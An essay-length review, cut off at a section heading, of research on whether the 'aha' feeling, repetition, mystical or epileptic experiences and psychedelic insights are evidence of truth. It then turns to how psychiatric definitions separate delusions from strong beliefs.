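Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) gave students four kinds of puzzle. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* lists these as anagrams, picture riddles called rebuses, fragmented line drawings and sets of three words. Given "crab", "pine" and "sauce", for example, students had to find the word that combines with all three, "apple". They had 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle, and then said whether the answer had come to them suddenly or by analysis.

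*Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, a Drexel University news release by Otto, reports that 94% of sudden answers to three-word puzzles were right, compared with 78% of analytic ones. On visual puzzles, 78% of sudden answers and 42% of analytic ones were right. The odds of being right were therefore between four and five times as high for sudden answers on both kinds of puzzle. But sudden answers to visual puzzles were only as accurate as analytic answers to word puzzles, so the reliability of the feeling varied with the kind of puzzle.

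Salvi's team suggests that in insight, the mind works on the puzzle unconsciously and delivers either a complete answer or none, while someone reasoning step by step has half-formed ideas to offer when time runs out. The timing of the mistakes fits this explanation. On the word puzzles, 34% of the answers from the last five seconds were wrong, against 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes came from analysis. So insight may look more accurate than analysis partly because the analytic answers include last-minute guesses.

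In a larger sample of more than 420 people, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* also found that sudden answers were more accurate than other answers on three kinds of word puzzle (63% against 38%, 38% against 19%, and 63% against 34%). On the second kind, most of the sudden answers were still wrong.

The advantage also depends on the type of puzzle. *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée Tourangeau, 2022) reports that it ranges from moderate to very large across studies, and that one research group failed to find it for visual and spatial puzzles. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (Wiley and Miller, 2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from verbal puzzles. Wiley and Miller gave 377 students four spatial puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them. Students reported the strongest aha moments when their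 first move was correct, although insight is supposed to come from overcoming a false start. Wiley and Miller conclude that people use clues, such as how quickly the answer came and how pleased they are to have it, to infer that they have had an insight. Koriat makes a similar argument about confidence.

### False insights

In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 students short films of magic tricks and asked how the magician did each trick. After each answer, the students rated how strong their aha moment was, from 0 to 100. Nobody told them whether they were right. Of their 1,778 solutions, 654 (37%) were correct.

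The average aha rating was 66.5 for correct solutions and 52.3 for wrong ones. Students were surer of their correct solutions, and said these had come more suddenly and felt more pleasant. Relief was associated with the aha moment only when the solution was correct, and surprise only when it was wrong, but both associations were weak.

Of the 1,124 wrong solutions, 417 had a higher aha rating than the average correct one. If half of the correct solutions, or 327, were also above that average, then 744 solutions came with a strong aha moment, and 44% of them were correct. The feeling would then be evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. It would raise the chance of being right from 37% to 44%, but a student who had it would still be more likely to be wrong.

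An aha moment may also make people less likely to accept correction. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, people compared their answers with the official ones and sometimes marked a wrong answer as right. Their aha ratings averaged 3.29 for those answers and 2.44 for wrong answers they marked as wrong. But some may have thought their own answer was as good as the official one.

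Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to produce false insights. Students studied ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then tried to solve four anagrams. One was a scrambled word from the list, one was a related word that was not on the list, and one was an unrelated word. The fourth was an anagram of "endanger" that the researchers had arranged to look like "gardener", which has almost the same letters.

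The 150 students had an aha moment for a wrong answer on 37% of the traps, compared with 7 to 9% of the other anagrams. A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested whether the trap needed both the related words and the misleading arrangement. This is how often people had a false insight on the trap anagrams:

| Words studied first | Letters arranged to mislead | Letters scrambled at random |
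|---|---|---|
| Related to the wrong answer | 24% | 12% |
| Unrelated | 7% | 9% |

The rate clearly rose only when people expected a certain kind of word and then saw something that resembled it. The man who sees signals in his neighbour's porch light may be in a similar position.

False insights felt slightly weaker than true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, people gave false insights an average rating of 5.8 and true insights 6.1 in the first experiment, and 5.4 and 6.1 in the second. A gap that small would hardly help anyone decide whether to trust a particular insight. The experiments do not show that false insights are common in ordinary life, because the researchers designed the tasks to produce them.

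### Borrowing an insight from an anagram

An aha moment might accompany a good idea without helping to persuade anyone of it, as a steam whistle accompanies an engine without driving it. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), who make this comparison in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tested the possibility by trying to attach an aha moment from a word game to a claim about the world.

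The researchers wrote 15 claims that nobody can show to be true or false. On each trial, a participant saw an incomplete claim, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", and had 15 seconds to unscramble the missing word, shown below it as "oinliusl". The participant then saw the whole claim, "Free will is a powerful illusion", and rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). After the rating, she said whether she had had an aha moment while working on the anagram. A control group rated the complete claims without anagrams. The researchers recruited 1,500 Americans, and then another 1,500 to test whether the results would replicate.

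| Average truth rating | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an aha moment | 7.21 | 7.34 |
| Claims without an aha moment | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| All claims, people given anagrams | 6.62 | 6.81 |
| All claims, people given no anagrams | 5.75 | 6.22 |

An aha moment made a small difference to a person's own ratings, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A person who had an aha moment with one claim and not with another would rate the first higher roughly 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The average rating moved from just on the false side of the scale's midpoint, 6.5, to somewhat on the true side. People became more inclined to believe the claims, but they were still far from certain.

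The comparison between people who were given anagrams and people who weren't is weaker than it looks. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved none or all of the anagrams, or who had reported an aha moment on none or all of them. These rules could only remove people from the anagram group, and in the first sample they left 443 people in it, compared with 807 in the control group. The people who remained may have differed from the control group in other ways, such as how hard they tried. Comparing each person's ratings only with their other ratings avoids this problem, though it leaves out everyone who never had an aha moment.

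In a second experiment, the researchers added hints to make the anagrams easier and assigned 1,564 people to four groups. One group did the task as before and rated the claims 6.94 on average. Another group solved each anagram without seeing the claim, waited ten seconds and then rated the claim, averaging 5.98. The other two groups worked on anagrams only after rating claims, and averaged 5.97 and 5.90. An aha moment raised ratings from 6.60 to 7.54 in the first group, but made no reliable difference after the delay (6.20 against 6.02). The paper reports analysing 676 people, but the sizes it gives for the four groups add up to 559.

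Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that people mistake the feeling of having solved the anagram for a sign that the claim is true, when the two come together. But the delay group also didn't see the claim while they worked on the anagram. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily, and have an aha moment, because the claim fits what she believes. Her aha moment would then result from her belief instead of causing it. The researchers reply that the most believed claims produced as many aha moments as the least believed ones. However, that compares averages over many people, and a claim that few people believe can still fit one person's beliefs very well.

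The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so prior beliefs can't easily explain why people who completed the claims themselves rated them about a point higher than those who did the anagrams separately. Working on a word inside a claim therefore probably makes the claim seem truer, but it is less certain that the aha moment causes this.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers used statements that can be checked. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) describes how people unscrambled a word in statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals" and then judged whether each statement was true. Solving the anagram raised their ratings of both true and false statements, most strongly when they had an aha moment. A feeling that raises both equally has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence that a statement is true.

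### Why repeated claims seem truer

Repeating a claim also makes it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes how Hasher and colleagues discovered it in 1977. They asked people to judge a mixture of true and false statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated. People rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true.

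*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result, which suggests that researchers had left some nonsignificant results unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a repeated statement would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time.

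*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) is one of the stronger single tests of the illusory truth effect. It is a registered report, which means that the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. Among the 567 people analysed, the average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The effect appeared immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw trivia statements up to 27 times, and the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them.

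The usual explanation is that the mind processes a claim more easily the second time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that ease can come from something relevant, such as a coherent argument, or something irrelevant, such as readable print. People notice the ease more than its source. According to Hassan and Barber, they learn to rely on it because ease and truth often do go together. In support, Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood and the effect of repetition reversed, as the conditional view would predict.

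According to a newer theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a claim, so they seem to belong together. Ye and colleagues think both this and the older explanation may be right. Under either one, repetition adds no information about whether the claim is true.

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know it is false. In the climate experiment, it raised belief in sceptical claims among people who accepted climate science. Paying people to be accurate does not remove the effect, which is less reliable for extremely implausible statements. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to persuade many people that their neighbour is sending coded signals.

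Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but this effect was smaller when people rated the statement's truth the first time they saw it (0.10) than when they did an unrelated task (0.42). This protection seems to wear off after about two days. Warning people that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. But when people received a specific sign that a statement was false, they later rated it as less true than new statements, on average.

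Most of these studies used trivia that the experimenters could look up. For opinions and other claims that cannot be verified, the estimated effect is 0.31. That estimate rests on only 12 results, but it suggests that the effect is about as strong for these claims as for others.

### Why a useful feeling can still mislead

If a cook starts making toast every evening, the smoke alarm becomes worse evidence of fire, although it sounds exactly the same.

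Suppose that an aha moment accompanies 40% of a person's correct ideas and 10% of her wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If something irrelevant then starts to produce the feeling in 30% of the cases where it would otherwise have been absent, the feeling will accompany 58% of her correct ideas and 37% of her wrong ones, and the ratio will fall to about 1.6. If half her ideas are correct, the chance that an idea with an aha moment is correct falls from 80% to 61%. She could not tell from the feeling itself that this had happened.

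People may also draw the wrong inference from experience. Solving a word puzzle can make people think they have seen the word before. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* suggests that this happens because people know that insights are memorable, so when a word comes with an insight, they conclude that they must be remembering it. In the same way, someone who has noticed that true ideas often come with a feeling of insight may assume that any idea that comes with one is true.

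Researchers disagree about what the click of an aha moment is. Laukkonen and colleagues favour the theory that it signals when a new idea fits what a person has already learned, which would make it only as reliable as that knowledge. Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues (2022), in *How Difficult Was It?*, found some support for the rival view that it comes from thinking suddenly becoming easier. Laukkonen and colleagues object that ease alone can't explain their results, because anagrams make a claim harder to read, and because aha moments raised truth ratings even among claims whose anagrams people had solved. But if the click comes from a shift from difficult to easy, solving an anagram is a good way to produce that shift.

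Both theories explain why insight works so well on word puzzles. The solver knows the words "crab apple", "pineapple" and "apple sauce", so the answer "apple" passes three tests as soon as it comes to mind. Few claims outside puzzles have to pass such exact tests.

McGuinness and colleagues asked 53 professional writers and 45 physicists to report their most creative idea of the day every evening for two weeks, say whether it had felt like an aha moment, and rate its creativity from 1 to 7. The participants rated the same ideas again six months later. At first, the writers rated their aha ideas 1.1 points higher than their other ideas, but after six months the gap was only 0.3. The physicists' gap hardly shrank, from 0.8 to 0.7. *The Aha! Glow* suggests that physicists can test the feeling because their problems usually have a right answer, while writers have no similar check on it. The ratings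 measured how creative people thought their ideas were, not whether the ideas were true, and writers and physicists differ in many other ways.

A laboratory experiment in the same paper supports this conclusion. When people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, independent judges tended to rate the ideas that came with stronger insights as more creative. But the strength of the insight was linked much more closely to people's ratings of their own ideas, so the feeling was somewhat informative and people gave it too much weight.

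Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues, in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, say that nobody yet knows whether insights about religion, politics or philosophy are as accurate as insights on laboratory puzzles. How often someone has insights also matters, and both psychosis and psychedelic drugs can cause a great many. We can't apply the 94% accuracy on word puzzles to the woman who is certain that all minds are one, because nobody has measured the accuracy of insights like hers.

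She can still ask what else might have produced the feeling, such as having heard the idea many times before it struck her as true. If she finds a cause like this, she should give the feeling less weight. If she finds none, she has learned less, because people are poor at noticing where a feeling of truth comes from. Waiting may help a little, as it did the writers. The anagram experiment does not show that a conviction fades with time, because its ten-second delay came before people saw the claim.

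## Certainty from mystical, drug-induced and epileptic experiences

Solving an anagram makes a claim seem slightly truer, but a mystical experience, a psychedelic drug or an epileptic seizure can leave a person completely sure that she has encountered the deepest truth there is, and she may stay sure for life. William James called this sense of revealed truth the noetic quality and examined it in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). His lectures on mysticism are in the Gifford Archives as *Lectures XVI and XVII*.

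James called a state mystical if it defies description and seems to those who have it to be a state of knowledge. Such states are also usually short, and the person often feels that a superior power has taken hold of her. James admitted that he knew them almost entirely at second hand, though nitrous oxide (laughing gas) had given him a sense that all the world's opposites melt into one. He wrote that the gas seems to reveal "depth beyond depth of truth", which fades as the person comes round. Any words that remain turn out to be nonsense, but she still feels that they meant something profound. The feeling of knowledge can therefore outlast whatever she thought she had learned, leaving her with no claim that could be true or false.

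James drew three conclusions about the authority of these states:

1. Well-developed mystical states usually have absolute authority over the people who have them, and have a right to it.
2. Nobody else has a duty to accept their revelations uncritically.
3. They show that ordinary waking consciousness is only one kind of consciousness, so it cannot be the sole judge of what people may believe.

He supported the first by arguing that a mystic's experience is as direct to her as sight is to everyone else. He also asked what right the majority has to make a man live differently if his mystical truth proves to be a force he can live by. That is a good reason to leave the man alone, but not a reason for him to think he is right.

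The first conclusion is also hard to reconcile with what James wrote about insanity. He described paranoia as religious mysticism turned upside down. The patient finds the same enormous importance in small events and feels the same sense of mission, but the powers he senses are hostile. James thought both kinds of experience come from the same region of the mind, below awareness, so people must sift and test whatever comes from there against the rest of experience. But he asked this only of people who are not mystics. If the woman who is certain that all minds are one may treat her conviction as absolutely authoritative, so may the man who is certain that his neighbour is sending him signals, because the signals strike him just as directly. It would be more consistent to ask both of them to test their convictions too.

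In his third conclusion, James says that mystical states offer hypotheses, which people may ignore but cannot refute. He leaves open whether these states are windows onto a wider world. So the woman may reasonably go on considering her claim, but she still needs evidence for it.

### Seizures that begin with certainty

In ecstatic epilepsy, a rare condition, seizures begin with bliss and a sense of complete clarity. The neurologist Fabienne Picard writes in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* (2023) that this first stage usually lasts from a few seconds to half a minute. The patient stays conscious during this stage, though a convulsion may follow. Dostoevsky had seizures like this and gave them to Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot*.

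Doctors originally thought that joy was the core of ecstatic epileptic seizures. After detailed interviews with patients, Picard proposed that a feeling of certainty comes first and produces the joy. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* (Gschwind and Picard, 2016) lists all 52 cases published by then. In one, a 39-year-old man described a continuous series of "aha!" moments, in which everything joined into one whole and his certainty was immune to rational doubt. In another, a 30-year-old woman saw a wise woman who presented her with the ultimate mission of her life. The patient could not make out the details, but they seemed extremely important, and she admitted reducing her medication to enhance the seizures. A physicist who had been an atheist told Picard that he became a Christian after his seizures.

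The evidence that certainty comes first is limited, because many of the 52 entries record only a pleasant feeling. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* (Picard, Bossaerts and Bartolomei, 2021) reports that all of the roughly 20 patients identified through interviews in Geneva and Marseille described mental clarity. But patients struggle to put the experience into words, so the interviewers' questions may have influenced their answers.

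Researchers have better evidence about where in the brain the feeling arises. *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus* notes that early attempts to locate it gave conflicting results. Doctors usually suspected the temporal lobe, but Picard and her colleagues looked at the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain that processes signals from inside the body. In a patient in Marseille, electrodes recorded a seizure spreading from the temporal lobe to the upper front part of the insula in less than a second, just as the ecstasy began. The ecstasy returned when doctors passed a current through the insula for three seconds, but not when they stimulated other regions.

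That patient already had ecstatic seizures, which might have altered her brain. *Insular Stimulation Produces Mental Clarity and Bliss* (Nencha, Spinelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a 51-year-old man whose epilepsy had never caused ecstasy. Doctors had put electrodes in his brain to find the source of his seizures before surgery, and he did not know when they switched on the current or how strong it was. He felt nothing up to 1.5 milliamps, a slight tingling in his trunk at 2, and as if he were falling into a void at 2.5. All three times they used 2.7 to 3 milliamps, he felt bliss. He said that everything seemed simplified and connected. He scored 130 out of 150 on a standard questionnaire about mystical experiences, including the maximum on the items about being certain he had encountered ultimate reality.

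The same procedure did not produce ecstasy in five other patients. Picard, Mulatti and colleagues have since reported, in *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, that it did in three more people without ecstatic epilepsy. They knew of only two earlier cases. The effect is therefore real but uncommon.

Picard's explanation starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive, including those from the body. The front of the insula registers any mismatch, which a person experiences as surprise or uncertainty. If a seizure or electrical stimulation prevents this, nothing seems out of place, and the person feels that she understands everything. But mismatches may still exist without being registered, so her feeling doesn't show that she is right. Picard presents this only as a hypothesis, and nobody yet knows why stimulating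 the insula has this effect in some people and not in others.

### Does a brain cause refute the belief?

James quotes the writer J. A. Symonds, who felt God's presence under chloroform during an operation. When he woke, he despaired because he thought abnormal excitement in his brain had misled him. Later he wondered whether the experience had been real after all.

Finding a belief's cause in the brain does not show that the belief is false, because true beliefs have causes in the brain too. When someone sees a tree, her visual cortex is active, and a neurologist could describe that activity in complete detail without giving anyone a reason to doubt that the tree is there.

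A better question is whether she would have been certain if the claim had been false. If there had been no tree, no light from it would have reached her eyes, and her visual cortex would have been in a different state. The man in Geneva felt that everything was connected when a doctor switched on a current. As far as anyone knows, he would have felt the same if things were not connected in that way, so his feeling is no evidence that they are. The current is an undercutting defeater rather than a rebutting one, because it removes the feeling's support for the claim without making the claim less probable than it was before he felt anything.

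A believer can reply that a physical cause sometimes helps people perceive what is there. Glasses and pressure on a closed eye both change what a person sees, but only glasses reveal something that is in the room. People know this because they can read a distant sign through their glasses and then walk up to it to check. Perhaps a seizure or a drug also reveals something real, but nobody can check the unity of all minds in this way.

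Sceptics also overreach when they argue that a natural cause for some of these experiences makes the rest worthless as evidence. Suppose seizures, drugs and exhaustion give 10 in every 1,000 people an overwhelming experience of unity, whether or not all minds are one. Suppose also that, if all minds are one, contact with that unity gives the experience to another five. Then 15 people per 1,000 would have the experience if the claim is true and 10 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Without natural causes, only contact with the unity would produce the experience, so a single case would prove the claim. Each natural cause that researchers find brings the ratio closer to 1, which weakens the evidence for the claim but never turns it into evidence against the claim.

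The figure of five is invented, and a sceptic would put it at zero. Brain research can show how often natural causes produce the experience, but not how often contact with a universal mind would.

The man with the neighbour is in a worse position than the woman. If he has an illness that makes ordinary events feel like messages, he would feel just as certain if his neighbour were innocent, so his certainty isn't evidence. His suspicion was also very unlikely to begin with, which leaves him almost no reason to believe it. The woman's claim has no known base rate, so learning that she would feel certain whether or not it was true would leave the question open.

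### How psychedelics change beliefs

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people who planned to take a psychedelic at a ceremony or another guided session. Participants rated 13 statements about the nature of reality a week before the session, four weeks after it and six months after it. One statement, for example, was that mind is a fundamental quality of everything in the universe. The researchers combined the ratings of nine statements into a score for how far a person rejected physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical.

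Of the 866 people who took part, only 122 were included in the comparisons over time. On average, these 122 moved away from physicalism, with an effect size of 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. If the changes were normally distributed, about two in three had moved away from physicalism by six months, and the rest towards it. People taking a psychedelic for the first time changed more (0.73 after six months).

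The survey had no comparison group, so Timmermann and colleagues also used a trial with 59 depressed patients. Thirty of them took two 25-milligram doses of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and a daily placebo. The other 29 took two 1-milligram doses and a daily antidepressant, escitalopram. After six weeks, only the psilocybin group had moved away from physicalism. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction (p = 0.041). A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Many patients could probably tell which dose they had taken.

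Studies that ask people to look back have found larger changes. *Navigating groundlessness* cites a survey by Davis and colleagues in which half of the people who had been atheists before taking the psychedelic DMT said they no longer were. Nayak and Griffiths asked people about a single psychedelic experience that had changed their beliefs, so their survey excluded anyone whose beliefs had stayed the same. According to *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, Nayak's team found little or no change when they later followed people over time. Psychedelics evidently change some people's view of reality, but nobody knows how often.

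The group, as well as the drug, may affect what a person comes to believe. In an exploratory analysis of Timmermann's survey, people who felt more emotionally in tune with the rest of their group moved further from physicalism, and the strength of this link depended on how much they tended to conform. If a person's new belief depends partly on the group, she might have become equally sure of something else in different company. James thought that the mystical feeling has no doctrine of its own and can combine with very different philosophies.

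People whose beliefs changed in this way also tended to feel better. To find out which beliefs were responsible, Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, gave 701 people who had taken psychedelics a questionnaire with 42 statements. The answers fell into two clusters, which they called Idealism and Materialism. In philosophy, idealism is the view that only consciousness exists. People who used psychedelics more often tended to score higher on Idealism, and people who scored higher on Idealism tended to report greater wellbeing. Neither Materialism nor the earlier score for rejecting physicalism in general accounted for the link between drug use and wellbeing.

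The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether idealism makes people happier or happier people are drawn to it. Even if idealism makes people happier, that is no evidence that it is true, because false beliefs can also comfort people.

### Why psychedelics may produce more false insights

According to Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston's REBUS model (short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), psychedelics weaken the brain's most general assumptions. Information that those assumptions would normally screen out can then change a person's mind. McGovern and colleagues (2024) build on this model to argue that psychedelics make insights, including false ones, more frequent and more convincing.

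According to replies to reviewers in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, the mind works out a simpler way of understanding something before the person is aware of it. When the idea reaches consciousness, it surprises the person and comes with a degree of confidence. Only ideas that arrive with high confidence feel like insights and change what the person believes. *Metacognitive Feelings of Epistemic Gain* (Seragnoli, 2025) similarly suggests that the noetic quality is a feeling of having gained knowledge, like the "aha!" of solving laboratory puzzles.

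The argument implies that a strong feeling of insight may be less reliable under the drug than when sober. In the earlier example, the person's feeling of insight has a likelihood ratio of 4, so 80% of her insights are right if half her ideas are. If only one idea in ten is right under the drug, because her usual assumptions are weaker, that figure falls to 31%, even if the feeling still distinguishes right ideas from wrong ones as well as before. If the drug also attaches the feeling to more of her wrong ideas, so that the ratio drops from 4 to 1.6, the figure is about 15%.

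These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. One reviewer, the psychologist Hartmut Blank, doubted whether such a general theory could ever be proved wrong, and wanted examples of specific beliefs that should change in specific ways. McGovern and colleagues also said in their replies that someone may have an insight that feels true but not change her beliefs until she has tested it.

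Beliefs that come from such experiences sometimes can't be tested. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand. During a psychedelic session, the thought comes to her that her mother, now dead, once put out a cigarette there. It feels true, and believing it could change how she sees her whole childhood. Carhart-Harris and Friston suggest, in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, that therapists might accept such experiences as "psychologically real", meaning that they fill a gap in a person's understanding. But they say that delusions may be psychologically real in the same sense, so calling her experience psychologically real does not help her decide whether her mother burned her.

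Insights under psychedelics can also be right. *How do psychedelics impact people with a history of non-affective psychosis*, an interview study, reports that six participants came to see that their hallucinations or delusions were false. One of them, John, took DMT while psychotic and realised that he was relying on an unreliable mind for information. He went to a doctor, who prescribed medication, and he recovered. The study cannot show how often this happens, and it does not show that psychedelics are safe for people with psychosis. The psilocybin trial excluded anyone with a personal or close family history of psychosis.

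### Can a psychedelic insight be knowledge?

The philosopher Chris Letheby wrote *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021) partly to answer the objection that psychedelic therapy works by giving people comforting delusions. He is a naturalist, which means roughly that he thinks nature is all there is and science is the best guide to it. He accepts that beliefs in a cosmic consciousness are probably false, but thinks patients get better because their beliefs about themselves change, for example when a smoker stops thinking of smoking as part of who he is.

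Jylkkä thinks that Letheby rules out too much. He argues that science describes the world through observations and models but does not tell us what things are in themselves, so a claim about what they are in themselves may lie outside science without contradicting it. He also argues that people know only their own consciousness in itself, because they know it by being it. He does not claim to have solved what he calls the hard problem of mysticism, which is how a mystical experience could reveal anything beyond one's own consciousness. The woman needs a solution, because her claim is about everyone's mind and she knows only her own in this way.

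Some philosophers judge a belief that comes from a drug experience by whether the person formed it in a reasonable way. They don't treat the experience as a direct view of reality, but they also don't reject the belief because it clashes with science. On this view, the drug lets a person take seriously ideas that she would normally dismiss, and once sober she can weigh them against everything else she knows. Someone who was 95% sure of physicalism might drop to 80% without being irrational.

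That could be reasonable if she realises that she had been too sure of physicalism before. But the fact that an idea came to her is not evidence that it is true. A chemist who dreams of a molecule's structure still has to test it by experiment, and nobody knows what experiment would test whether all minds are one.

In *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, Caporuscio (2022) asks whether insights about oneself are more trustworthy than insights about the world, as Letheby's argument requires. Letheby concedes that psychedelics produce both genuine and false insights about the self, and that no general formula separates them. He relies on patients to check their insights with a therapist once they are sober. Caporuscio replies that people could check insights about the world in the same way. Weaker assumptions can also help people gain insights about the world, as well as the self. For example, people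 usually see a hollow mask as an ordinary face because they expect faces to stick out, but there is some evidence that people on psychedelics see it more accurately.

Her own answer is that beliefs about oneself can become true because a person acts on them. She imagines Maria, who comes out of a session with three new beliefs: that she deeply wants to be close to people, that a relative she thought selfish is really anxious, and that all moments in time are equally real. Suppose the first is false at the time, because Maria has been content to live apart from others for years. If she believes it and starts opening up to her family, it may be true a few months later. She has much less influence over her relative's motives, and none over the nature of time.

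Caporuscio warns that this can also be harmful, because someone who comes out of a bad trip convinced that she can never be happy may live in a way that makes the belief true.

Maria's certainty was something like a resolution, which can come true if she keeps it. It was not evidence that she wanted to be close to people when she first felt certain. The woman and the man can't make their beliefs true in this way. The man might turn his neighbour into an enemy by treating him as one, but that would not make the porch light a code.

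## What psychiatry means by a delusion, and whether the definition separates it from strong belief

Psychiatrists would probably call the man's belief about his neighbour a delusion, but few would say the same of the woman's belief that all minds are one. Both people feel certain, and neither can prove their belief to anyone else. Psychiatrists have tried several times to define what makes a belief like the man's different.

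Most definitions of delusion go back to the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers. According to *Understanding delusions*, he described delusions as beliefs that are held with extraordinary certainty, do not change in response to experience or compelling argument, and have impossible content. *Paranoid atmospheres* adds that, for Jaspers, a man with a delusion of persecution takes himself to know, not merely believe, that someone is persecuting him.

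Jaspers himself thought these marks were superficial and that the important question was how the belief arose. If a man hears voices and concludes that his neighbour is transmitting them, a psychiatrist can follow his reasoning, and Jaspers would call the belief only "delusion-like". A true, or primary, delusion begins with the meaning itself. The man sees the porch light flicker and is immediately certain that it is meant for him, and nobody can understand how the belief grew out of the rest of his life.

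This test depends on the psychiatrist as well as the patient. In *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2024) argues that finding a belief impossible to understand shows more about the listener's lack of information and imagination than about the speaker's sanity. Mystical insights also often come without reasoning, so the directness of the man's belief does not distinguish it from the woman's.

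### From false beliefs to fixed beliefs

Psychiatrists in the United States diagnose patients with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The glossary of its fourth edition, DSM-IV, defines a delusion as a false belief, based on a wrong inference about external reality, that a person keeps despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else thinks. The definition excludes beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith.

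The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes several objections to this definition from the psychologist Max Coltheart. He suggests that a true belief could be a delusion if the person had no good reason for it, and that a whole community could share a delusion. He also objects that a patient who believes he has no bodily organs is surely deluded, though his belief is not about external reality.

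The next edition, DSM-5 (2013), replaced "erroneous beliefs" in its chapter on psychotic disorders with "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Structure of the Psychotic Disorders Classification in DSM-5* (2013), by psychiatrists who worked on the chapter, explains that it is often difficult or impossible to establish that a belief is untrue. But the glossary's definition hardly changed and still contains the word "false". *Delusion in DSM V response to Lisa* (2013), a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, complains that the glossary ignored problems critics had raised repeatedly. DSM-5 therefore contains two definitions, and a true belief can be a delusion only under the one in the chapter.

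The World Health Organization's ICD-11 describes a delusion as a belief that is "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others", according to *Delusion*, a page in the French medical catalogue CISMeF. Because of the "or", a true belief can count as a delusion if nobody else holds it.

| Definition | Truth | Evidence | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaspers's three marks | Impossible | Experience and argument do not shift it | Not mentioned |
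| DSM-IV glossary | False | The person keeps it despite obvious proof | Culture does not ordinarily accept it |
| DSM-5 chapter, core wording | Not mentioned | It does not change when evidence conflicts with it | Not mentioned |
| ICD-11 | Untrue, or not shared by others | Evidence changes it briefly or not at all | Culture does not ordinarily accept it |

### Does a delusion have to be false?

Jaspers thought that a delusion could be true. A pathologically jealous man's wife may be having an affair, but he is still deluded, because he believes it for the wrong reasons. The man who thinks his neighbour is a spy would still be deluded if he were right, provided he had no better evidence than a porch light.

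Clinicians can also make the opposite error and mistake a true report for a delusion. In *Beliefs About Delusions*, Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2003) describe this as the Martha Mitchell effect, named after the wife of President Nixon's attorney general. Mental health practitioners thought her persistent reports of corruption in the White House were delusional until the Watergate investigation proved her right. Bell and colleagues point out that clinicians make little effort to check claims of persecution, which is understandable because the evidence is seldom available in a consulting room.

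A woman treated for six years for believing that her husband was unfaithful might be an example of either a delusion or a strong belief. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* reports that three antipsychotic drugs had no effect on her belief, and that her doctors then tried electroconvulsive therapy. Immediately after the first session, her husband confessed to an affair of more than five years and a secret second marriage, and demanded that the psychiatrist not tell her. His denials had been the doctors' main evidence that she was wrong.

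The report still defends the diagnosis, but the unexplained expenses and changes of routine she noticed are what a secret second marriage might produce. Suppose that one husband in ten is unfaithful, and that clues like these are three times as common when the husband is unfaithful. They would raise the chance that she was right from 10% to 25%, which justifies suspicion but not certainty. She had also believed it for four years before her treatment began, so the belief may be older than the affair, in which case it was false at first and became true later.

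Judging whether a belief is impossible is not much easier. Bell and colleagues cite studies in which psychiatrists often disagreed about which delusions were bizarre, and DSM-5 no longer gives bizarre delusions a special role in diagnosing schizophrenia. ICD-11 keeps impossible content only for a subtype. CISMeF's *Bizarre delusion* describes that subtype as involving something people in the patient's culture would regard as physically impossible.

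### Are delusions more fixed than other beliefs?

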